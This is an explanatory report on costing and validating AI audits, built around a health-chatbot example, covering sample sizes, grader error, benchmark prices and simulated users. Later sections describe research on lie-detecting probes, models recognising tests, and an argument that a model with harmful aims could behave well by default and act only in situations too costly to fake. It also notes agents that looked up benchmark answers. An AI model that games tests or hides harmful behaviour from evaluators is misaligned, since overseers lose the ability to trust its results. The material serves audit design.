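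Published results do not always make the unit clear. Kaur gives the example of a test in which Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, answered 328 prompts five times each, making 1,640 responses. Four of the prompts led to a response that graders judged more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic did not report how many responses were harmful, so a reader can work out the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of harmful responses among all those the model gave.

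The unit changes again when a person is attacking the system. An expert might send a hundred messages, but Kaur counts them as one trial because each is based on the reply to the last. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different expert or at least no memory of the first attempt.

### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the doctors recognise every piece of dangerous advice. Real graders make mistakes, and auditors increasingly use AI models as graders to save money. A grader's accuracy is usually described by its sensitivity, the share of dangerous conversations it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe conversations it doesn't flag.

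When failures are rare, small errors in specificity distort the measured failure rate the most. If 10 of a chatbot's 10,000 conversations are dangerous, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will flag 9 of the dangerous conversations and about 100 of the safe ones. The measured rate is then about 11 in 1,000, eleven times the true rate of 1 in 1,000.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* gives a formula for removing this bias:

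corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, it returns exactly 1 in 1,000. But the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample graded by people, and small errors in those estimates can change the result a lot. If the auditor estimated the specificity at 99.1% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would double, and at 98.9% it would fall below zero.

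*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation (2026)* tested several methods of correcting graders' scores on mathematics and biology answers. The uncorrected scores failed in every comparison between models. In mathematics, one correction failed even though the checks the study recommends gave favourable results. In biology, where the graders were poor, no method fully succeeded. These tests measured general accuracy, where errors are common. Measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires a grader that makes far fewer mistakes.

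It is usually safer for doctors to read every conversation that the AI model flags. In the example, they would read about 109 conversations instead of 10,000, and the false alarms would disappear. The missed cases would remain, so the auditor would need more trials. A grader that catches 90% of dangerous conversations raises the number of trials required from 2,995 to 3,328, and one that catches half raises it to 5,990. To measure the grader's sensitivity, the auditor also needs a set of conversations that doctors already know to be dangerous. The company's complaint files, if it has kept them, are a good place to look.

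### Getting more from each trial

The numbers so far apply when the auditor draws trials at random. Choosing trials more carefully can sometimes support the same claim with far fewer of them. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed a method for auditing a model's fairness from its outputs alone. It estimates how much more accurately the model ranks cases for one group of people than for another, for example when it should score hateful comments above harmless ones.

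Their program trains two small stand-in models on the system's answers so far. Both must closely match those answers, but one makes the system look as unfair as possible in one direction, and the other in the opposite direction. The gap between them shows how much is still uncertain. The program then tests the real system on the cases where the stand-ins differ most, retrains them, and repeats until the gap is small enough.

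| System audited | Permitted error | Random sampling, balanced by group | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with a bias planted by the researchers | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| The same detector | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing people's occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| The same model | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The largest reduction, 41 times fewer queries, came from a deliberately biased detector and a strict limit on error. For GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, the method needed about five times fewer queries at the strict limit and less than a third fewer at the looser one. During the first 100 to 120 queries to that model, the method was less accurate than ordinary sampling. Its stated range of uncertainty contained the true value in only about a third of the checks, although it usually missed by a small amount.

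Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated training takes a lot of time and computing power, which conflicts with their aim of helping auditors who have little money. The method makes most sense when each query is expensive or the company limits how many the auditor may send. It also needs cases with known correct answers. The study measured differences between groups, so the method's savings don't carry over to searching for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

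Auditors can also get more evidence from each trial by using skilled attackers. In an illustration by Kaur that uses invented percentages, a team of experts breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries once and fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark aimed at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. To measure a real team's percentages, an auditor would need reference models already known to be safe or unsafe. Kaur finds that developers often have such models but almost never report how their testers perform against them. Even a team with known success rates couldn't confirm the chatbot company's claim, because that claim is about how often ordinary patients get dangerous advice.

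For very rare failures, access to a model's word probabilities can replace most of the trials. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) start with versions of a model from before and after safety training, which made failures rarer by changing the probability of each possible next word. They reverse that change and continue past the original version until failures are common. They count the failures there, use the word probabilities to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as they move back toward the safety-trained model, and extend that trend to estimate its failure rate.

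This took about 1,000 graded runs for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, where ordinary sampling can take hundreds of thousands. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate the researchers found by direct counting. One of the others was about eight times too low, an error that in an audit would make a system look much safer than it is. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one small model, on fixed prompts that asked for short pieces of code. A chatbot that answers thousands of different patients is a much harder case. Even if it could be off by a factor of three, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would comfortably support the company's claim, but an estimate of 1 in 2,000 would leave the claim in doubt.

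### What deeper access can replace

Goyal and colleagues directly measured the trade-off between access, data and computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit models. Each probe received a set amount of information about the model it was auditing and produced a verdict, which the researchers compared with the known answer. They varied the three resources separately and together, and repeated the training 64 times for each combination to account for chance.

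| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers |
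| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, and its raw score is the number it converts into a yes-or-no prediction. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. The researchers used the probe's number of parameters, or weights, to represent the auditor's computing power.

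For the fairness gap, most of the reduction in error came from more data and computing power. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it doesn't give the number of false alarms an auditor would face, which could be large even with a high AUROC if lies were rare.

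How well manipulated answers could be detected depended mostly on access. With only the final prediction, AUROC was 0.50, the level of chance. Adding the raw score raised it by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

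For detecting lies, the largest gain came from access to the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer, the probes reached 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. With no hidden layers, they reached 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Results for individual models differed from the averages. With the reply text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma. More transcripts could make up for the missing layers on Mistral's model, but not on the others. An access rule based on tests of one model may therefore require too much or too little access for another.

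The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. The researchers trained these probes on replies from models that had been told to deceive the user about simple true-or-false statements. On new kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a harmful question, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, it fell to about 0.5. More transcripts often made performance on new lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the probes had adapted too closely to the lies they were trained on.

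These results have other limits. Two of the three tasks used very small classifiers with five input features and artificial data, and nobody knows whether the same pattern would hold for a large commercial model. The third used real language models, but their lies came from a benchmark rather than ordinary use. The probes are also only one way to audit a model, so a better method might get more from the same resources.

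Even so, the results can help someone draw up a budget. In the lie-detection task, access to one hidden layer helped more than 2,900 extra transcripts, which someone would have to produce and label. If a company offers that layer, an auditor may be able to spend much less on data. Paying for access to the deeper layers would usually be a waste, because they added almost nothing. In the fairness task, an auditor would do better to spend the money on queries from the start.

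Since black-box access could be enough for the chatbot company's claim, the auditor should spend most of the budget on conversations and grading, and ask for internal access only if the company seems to be substituting answers. When the right level of access is less obvious, a small pilot is more realistic than the full experiment, which the auditor can't repeat because it requires every level of access and the correct answers in advance. With 100 labelled cases and temporary access to one layer, the auditor could compare the detector's results with and without that layer, ideally on a kind of failure it has not seen before, and then decide whether to buy more labelled cases or more access.

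## Costing a test in a simulated environment

To test a system in a simulated environment, the auditor writes scenarios, builds the environment and its tools, runs the model, grades the results and checks the graders. Some scenarios are faulty and need repair. The auditor may also pay people to do the same tasks for comparison. Each new version of the system needs another test. Most published cost figures cover only running the model, which can be a small part of the total.

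| Part of the budget | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Writing scenarios | The number of different scenarios |
| Building the environment and its tools | How realistic it has to be; fixed once built |
| Running the model | The number of runs and the length of each |
| Grading | The number of runs and of points to check in each |
| Checking the graders | Mostly fixed, since a sample is enough |
| Repairing broken tasks | The number of different scenarios |
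| Measuring human performance | The number of tasks and the time people need for each |
| Testing a new version | Running and grading again; most of the rest is reusable |

### Writing the scenarios and building the environment

Writing a task usually costs far more than running a model on it once. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked 18 people in the industry about the environments AI companies buy to train agents (models that carry out tasks by using software). Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one person mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the price of each.

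Companies buy these environments mainly for training, but a test needs the same parts. An auditor may have to buy exclusive rights, which cost four to five times the usual price, because otherwise the developer could buy the same tasks and train its model on them.

AI can write scenarios much more cheaply. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of generating at least 50 questions for each of 43 occupations at less than $1,000, or under 50 cents a question. It estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic work tasks, cost at least $500,000 for 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, or about $380 a task. This estimate covers only expert reviews, five per task at 109 minutes each, and leaves out the time spent drafting the tasks. The difference therefore mostly reflects the cost of having experts check the questions.

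At $200 each, 2,995 scenarios would cost the health chatbot's auditor $599,000. A more realistic approach is for doctors to write a smaller set of cases and for a program to vary the symptoms, ages, medicines and writing styles enough that the patients aren't near-copies of one another.

The software that runs the test is another fixed cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports that setting up a single existing benchmark could take a person-week. The team's shared software cut this to hours, and it also cut the time for running the tests from weeks to hours by using hundreds of machines at once. Building such software for one audit would make little sense because it is a large engineering project, but the team has published theirs for others to use.

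### Running the model

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed the costs after the leaderboard had grown to 242 complete passes through a benchmark, which cost about $46,000 in total.

| What the agent has to do | Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one pass | Highest cost of one pass | Median cost per task |
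|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve airline customers | TAU-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| Solve programming-contest problems | USACO | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |
| Reproduce published research | CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| Answer questions that need web searches | GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| Fix faults in software | SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
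| Use websites | Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |

The wide range of costs within each benchmark comes from the choice of model and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and decides when it should try again). Fixing one software fault cost between 8 cents and $32. Spending more didn't reliably produce better results. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites one combination that cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the website tasks, and another that cost $171 and completed 42%. An audit has to test the combination the company uses, so the auditor can't save money by switching to a cheaper one. The auditor should find out what that system costs to run before agreeing on a fee.

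Recent prices vary just as much. One pass through the 555 simulated office tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) cost $4.77 with the cheapest model, $191 with the most expensive and $16.12 with the most accurate. These amounts exclude the cost of the simulator and of the model that judged the results. *CRM-Agent-Bench* gives no price for some models because the researchers ran them on their own machines, although those machines also cost money.

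Sometimes the environment costs more than the model. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, which meant running experiments on specialised chips. Its 396 runs cost $4,835, of which $3,776 was for the chips. For one inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the chips cost $1,338 and the model usage cost $15.

### Why long conversations cost more

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Each time a model replies, it has to process the whole conversation so far. If every turn adds t tokens, a conversation of k turns requires this many input tokens:

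t × k × (k + 1) ÷ 2

Fifteen turns require 120t and thirty require 465t, so doubling the length of the conversation almost quadruples the input. *Proof of Time* (2026) found in practice that raising an agent's limit from 15 messages to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally.

Caching offsets much of this. The AI company stores text that the model has already processed and charges less when the model uses it again. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), where agents search scanned financial records, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used about 2.3 million stored tokens per attempt. Stored tokens cost $0.20 per million and new ones $4. The average attempt cost $1.56 and would have cost about $10 without caching. An auditor who prices every token as new could therefore produce an estimate several times too high.

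### Longer tasks and falling prices

Token prices have fallen quickly. In September 2025, Kapoor and colleagues paid $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1. By October 2026, *TreasuryQA Bench* listed Opus at $4 and $20, so a test that used the same number of tokens would cost 73% less.

But newer tests use many more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and sometimes billions on one that would take a week. At the average price for Opus 5.5 in *TreasuryQA Bench*, a billion tokens would cost about $630. AISI has tested the relationship between human time and token use only on software and cybersecurity tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot.

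The longest tests are already expensive. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Many software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task, but one *MirrorCode* run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June. In a shorter run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a set of biology programs in 14 hours for $251. The *MirrorCode* leaderboard uses 30 tasks with three runs each, so at $251 a run, testing one model would cost about $22,600. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports a cost of $11,354 for one pass through LoopsBench, another set of long programming tasks, and used only a quarter of the tasks to save money.

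Limiting tokens also saves money, but it can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. An auditor who wants to show that a model can't carry out a cyberattack therefore needs a high limit, and should check whether the score is still rising when the test reaches it. The health chatbot's auditor can probably use a much lower limit, because on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

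Testers can also save money by waiting for prices to fall. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, while thorough testing of the newest models might cost millions of dollars a year. But by the time a test becomes cheap, so has the ability it measures, and many more people can use it.

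If the auditor only needs to rank systems, running some of the tasks is enough. Ndzomga kept the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly preserved the agents' ranking. Predicting their actual scores from the smaller set was much harder. The method could help a hospital choose between two chatbots, but it couldn't show that either gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000.

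### Grading the results and checking the graders

Grading can cost more than running the model. Hugging Face gives the example of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers and a judge model grades its work against 8,316 criteria. Each attempt cost about $400 to run with OpenAI's o1. Grading an attempt cost $66 with a smaller model but would have cost about $830 with o1.

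Graders also need testing before anyone relies on them. One supplier told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader that models can't cheat. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of TAU-bench. An auditor can check for such faults cheaply by first grading a few deliberately useless systems. For the health test, one could be a chatbot that answers every message with "see a doctor". It would probably pass, which would show the client that the claim covers only whether the chatbot is dangerous, not whether it is helpful.

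People still do much of the checking. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit METR, describes testing a new model with six runs per task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people review runs in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

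Kapoor and colleagues used AI to search their records and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also found that one scaffold had leaked test data to the agents. By then they had paid for the runs and had to discard the results. Searching the records of a small pilot would have cost much less.

### Finding and repairing broken tasks

A broken task may have a wrong reference answer, leave out something the model needs to know, or use a grader that rejects good solutions. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* found major faults in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks it checked. The rate was 41.5% for medical tasks and 42.2% for safety tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised models' average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

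These checks cost only $200 to $400 for 500 tasks, mainly because of caching. In a typical check, the agent uses 100,000 to 600,000 cached tokens, which cost 5 to 30 cents at $0.50 per million but would cost 50 cents to $3 at the ordinary price of $5 per million. When it checks a harder task, the agent also writes about 10,000 tokens, which adds about 25 cents. The estimate uses prices from May 2026 and a sample of only 60 checks, ten from each of six benchmarks.

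The $200 to $400 doesn't include paying people to confirm the findings. When reviewers examined 56 major faults that the agent had reported, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. At the average fault rate, the agent would flag about 130 of 500 tasks. If an expert who charges $100 an hour spent half an hour on each, the review would cost $6,500, at least 16 times as much as the automated check. The agent also misses some faults. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, it found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had corrected.

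### Paying people for a comparison

Some claims compare an AI system with people, so the auditor has to pay people to do the same tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills that could be misused, paid biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours per task. A biologist who used all five hours earned only $40 an hour, though every participant needed a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience. The researchers also had to check that nobody had used AI, partly by taking screenshots of the biologists' work.

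More careful comparisons cost more. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems and experts, recruited 24 experts, paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, and then had at least two attempt each task. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for human work in a 2026 experiment described by The Decoder, the reading alone would cost $14,400 to $57,600.

For very long tasks, paying a person to do the same work for comparison may be unaffordable. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild the biology programs that Claude rebuilt for $251. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, one human attempt would cost $12,000 to $102,000. That range of weeks is a guess, and some benchmarks of this kind rely on such guesses because nobody has paid to measure how long a person takes.

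The chatbot company's claim gives a fixed rate, so the auditor doesn't need to compare the chatbot with humans. The auditor would need to if the company claimed that its chatbot gives dangerous advice half as often as nurses do. If the nurses' rate were 1 in 1,000, the test would need about 37,000 conversations with the chatbot and another 37,000 with nurses. At an assumed $10 per conversation, the conversations with nurses alone would cost $370,000.

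### What automation makes cheaper

AI models can now hold the test conversations, grade them and search the records for anything strange. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic developed, does the first two. One model invents a user from a short description and talks to the system under test, and another scores the conversation on up to 38 aspects of the system's behaviour. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and handed it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026.

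A full audit with Petri's standard settings covers more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* says this takes a few hours and a "non-trivial" amount of money, but gives no figure. The price depends on the three models the auditor chooses. An auditor can estimate it by running five scenarios and scaling up their price to the full set, with some allowance for scenarios that run longer.

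Automation saves less on designing a good test. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, who helped build *MirrorCode*, guessed that AI had doubled his speed but was very uncertain. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said the bottleneck in a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems was finding suitable problems, and he reviewed every one himself. For the health chatbot, doctors still have to decide what counts as dangerous advice, and someone has to judge whether the simulated patients write enough like real ones.

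### The price of the chatbot test

Suppose the auditor needs 30 days of work to build the test and uses an AI model to grade the conversations. With assumed prices, the budget is:

| Item | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 person-days to build the test | $1,000 a day | $30,000 |
| 2,995 simulated conversations | $1 each | $2,995 |
| 150 checks by clinicians | $10 each | $1,500 |
| Total | | $34,495 |

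The 30 days cover defining dangerous advice, preparing the patient cases and software, and writing the report. The $1 pays for the chatbot, the simulated patient and the AI grader. A clinician who charges $120 an hour and needs five minutes per conversation would cost $10 a check. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, clinicians will use about 30 checks on those. The remaining 120 checks can be used to test the grader on other conversations, including some known to be dangerous.

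The assumption of $1 per conversation is plausible. *Risky-Bench* (2026) ran about 1,000 safety tests of 20 turns on each of seven models and estimated the cost at $50 to $500 per model, or 5 to 50 cents a test. But the prices and token counts it lists for Claude Haiku 4.5 give $1,050 instead of $500, or slightly more than $1 a test. The tests involved tools and long reasoning, which a health conversation may not need.

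Even if each conversation cost $3, the total would rise only to $40,485. An error in the estimate for building the test would change the total far more, because building accounts for 87% of the budget. If building the test took five people a month, or about 100 person-days, as in Stein and colleagues' upper estimate for non-critical risks, the total would rise to $104,495.

The total cost also depends on the grader. If clinicians read every conversation, the checks would cost $29,950 and the total would be $62,945. The auditor could run a larger test with an AI grader for less. Holding 19,400 conversations would give an honest company a better chance of passing, and the total would be about $59,100 if the number of clinician checks grew in proportion.

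### What budgets leave out

A common error is to count only model usage. For the chatbot, the total would then be $2,995, less than a tenth of the full price. Researchers often publish such figures because they are easy to calculate from AI companies' bills. *ShellBench* (2026), for example, states that its cost estimates leave out grading, infrastructure and some repeated attempts. Even a budget for model usage alone should include the runs needed to develop the test. *Proof of Time* spent $11,364 on model usage across all its experiments.

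Budgets also tend to assume that every scenario works. If 41.5% of the chatbot's scenarios had major faults, as in the medical benchmarks, the auditor would have to replace about 1,243 conversations. The new conversations would cost $1,243, but five days of repairing the scenarios would add $5,000. The auditor should decide which scenarios are faulty without looking at the chatbot's answers. Otherwise, the auditor could easily discard a dangerous answer by blaming the scenario.

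Another error is to budget for only one test. If the chatbot company releases a new version every month, each repeat test needs 2,995 conversations and 150 checks, plus perhaps three days to update the scenarios and write the report. Each repeat costs $7,495, so twelve tests in a year, including the more expensive first one, would cost $116,940.

The fixed costs can also recur. METR (2026) reported that most of the tasks in its original measurements had taken people eight hours or less, so it has to build longer ones as models improve. The health chatbot's scenarios won't become too easy as models improve, but once the company has seen them, it could train the chatbot to handle them. The auditor should keep some scenarios secret and budget for replacing those the company has seen.

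## Checking whether a simulated result holds in real use

The result of the $34,495 test of the health chatbot could be wrong for real patients even if the software works and the grader makes no mistakes. The auditor may have left out unusual cases or simplified the data. Simulated patients may not write like real ones, and the chatbot may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

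### Missing cases and simplified data

Suppose 1% of real patients ask about a dose for a small child, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10% of those conversations but in only 1 in 5,000 of the rest. Its overall rate is about 1.2 in 1,000, so the company's claim is false. If the auditor forgot to include small children in the simulation, the chatbot would have a 55% chance of giving no dangerous advice in 2,995 conversations. It would almost certainly pass the larger test, which allows up to 12 dangerous conversations out of 19,400. Simulating more conversations would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate for the wrong mix of patients.

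Competition regulators face a similar problem when they test the algorithms of online marketplaces. Oxera says a marketplace's ranking algorithms interact constantly with advertising auctions, changing prices and customers' reactions, so a company can't easily copy the whole system offline. Companies are also under pressure from privacy law to use artificial or heavily aggregated customer data in the copy, and the test may then understate how much a marketplace favours its own products. Oxera considers a perfect copy disproportionately expensive and often infeasible, and regulators with a legal deadline may not have time to wait for one.

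Oxera suggests measuring how much the copy distorts the results. Analysts work out which factors best predict the outcome in the live system, then do the same in the copy. In an invented example, whether the marketplace owns a product has an importance score of 0.35 in the live rankings but 0.05 in the copy, which suggests that the copy is missing something important.

The health chatbot's auditor could check whether a patient's age, language and medicines predict the chatbot's advice in the simulation the same way they do in the company's logs. This works only for fairly common outcomes, such as advice to see a doctor. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were dangerous, a test of 2,995 would contain about three dangerous ones, too few to show what predicts them.

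### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from the benchmark TAU-bench. The same agent served them all. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An auditor who happened to choose the simulator that produced the highest success rate would have measured a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, and so missed about two in five failures.

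Most simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give names, order numbers and dates at once, whereas a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers were also less likely to complain when something went wrong. A simulated patient with the same habits would list every symptom and medicine in the first message, so the auditor would not find out whether the chatbot asks about them.

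More capable models didn't reliably behave more like people when used as simulators. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 in a trial of 50 tasks. Four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour didn't match real people either.

Automatic grading caused a separate error. TAU-bench counts a task as a success if the database ends up in the expected state. The people who played the customers judged 70.6% of the tasks graded as failures to be successes, and a third of the tasks graded as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement may come from known faults in the benchmark. Even so, an auditor should ask some real users whether they got what they needed.

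A simulation's error can vary in size and direction within one test. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulation understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix both errors. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

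Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were playing a role, and customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulators. Neither study involved patients, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations. The chatbot's auditor would therefore need a separate comparison with patients.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to check its answers, or worse because it expects its actions to have no consequences. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

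*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The two studies used different transcripts, so their scores are not directly comparable.

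These scores show how well models can tell tests from real use when asked directly, but not how often they consider this unprompted or act on their conclusions. About 11% of the variation had nothing to do with testing and depended on which model had written the transcript. Every model that Li and colleagues compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They also measured how often the models mentioned, unasked, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned in writing first. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. The researchers found no sabotage, but they caution that a model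 might sabotage research only if it was confident that nobody would catch it.

They also tried to build a test that models could not recognise. They started with records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They had a model summarise the tasks, then ran those tasks again in a simulation that closely copied the tool. They then showed models one real session and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to be the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

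When the researchers used the same simulation for the sabotage scenarios, the models could still tell that these were tests, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. Better software can make a test's surroundings more realistic, but a rare and serious event will still look unusual. For the health chatbot, the auditor should mix dangerous cases with ordinary complaints in about the proportions found in the logs, and avoid putting several emergencies in one conversation. A simulation that seems real to the models in this experiment, which date from 2025, may not seem real to later ones, since Li and colleagues found that newer models recognise tests better.

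### What a situation would cost to stage

A capable model might be able to identify real use without finding any flaw in a test, by estimating what the situation would have cost to stage. If the cost was more than any evaluator would pay, the model could conclude that the situation was real. A fake message from a patient costs a few cents, but a convincing copy of a large company's internal network would need years of emails, accounts and software that agreed with one another, which few evaluators could afford.

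A model with harmful aims could use this reasoning to avoid detection by behaving well by default and acting on those aims only in situations too expensive to fake. It would then pass every test anyone could afford, and the results would not show how it would behave when it could do the most harm.

This argument assumes a model that has harmful aims, plans ahead and knows roughly how developers test. It shows that ordinary testing could miss such a model, not that one exists. It also assumes that important work will put models in situations too expensive to stage. That seems likely, because companies develop capable agents to use them on real records and systems, and every detail added to a staged situation has to be consistent with all the others.

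The weakest assumption is that the model can correctly estimate what a fake scenario would cost to build. An outsider might have to invent a company's records, but the company could use its real ones to stage the same test cheaply. Evaluators can also build a fake as the test runs. In Petri, an automated testing tool, if the model under test shows suspicion, the model running the test can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. This would be harder in a long, complex scenario, where a suspicious detail might depend on something from hours before.

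If a model can distinguish tests from real use, one option is to give it the same limited information in both. If the information were limited only in tests, full access would be a sign of real use. But an agent that prepares a company's tax return needs the company's accounts, so the limits could make it useless. Another option is to monitor the model during real work, which doesn't require a convincing simulation but may detect some kinds of harm too late.

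Even simulated tests that a model could not tell from real use would not catch every model, because a model could misbehave at random and only rarely. If evaluators ran N such tests for every real use, the chance that the first misbehaviour happened in a test would be about N ÷ (N + 1). That is 50% with one test per real use and about 1% with one test per hundred real uses.

The argument matters much more for an agent with wide access to a hospital's computer systems than for the health chatbot. Almost any conversation with a patient is easy to fake, so a chatbot that reasoned this way would have to treat every conversation as a possible test and behave well throughout.

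### Tests built from real conversations

Evaluators can avoid much of the cost of building realistic tests by starting from real conversations. OpenAI does this with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent user conversations, removes the older model's last reply, and has a new model write a replacement. It then checks the new reply for undesired behaviour without showing it to the user.

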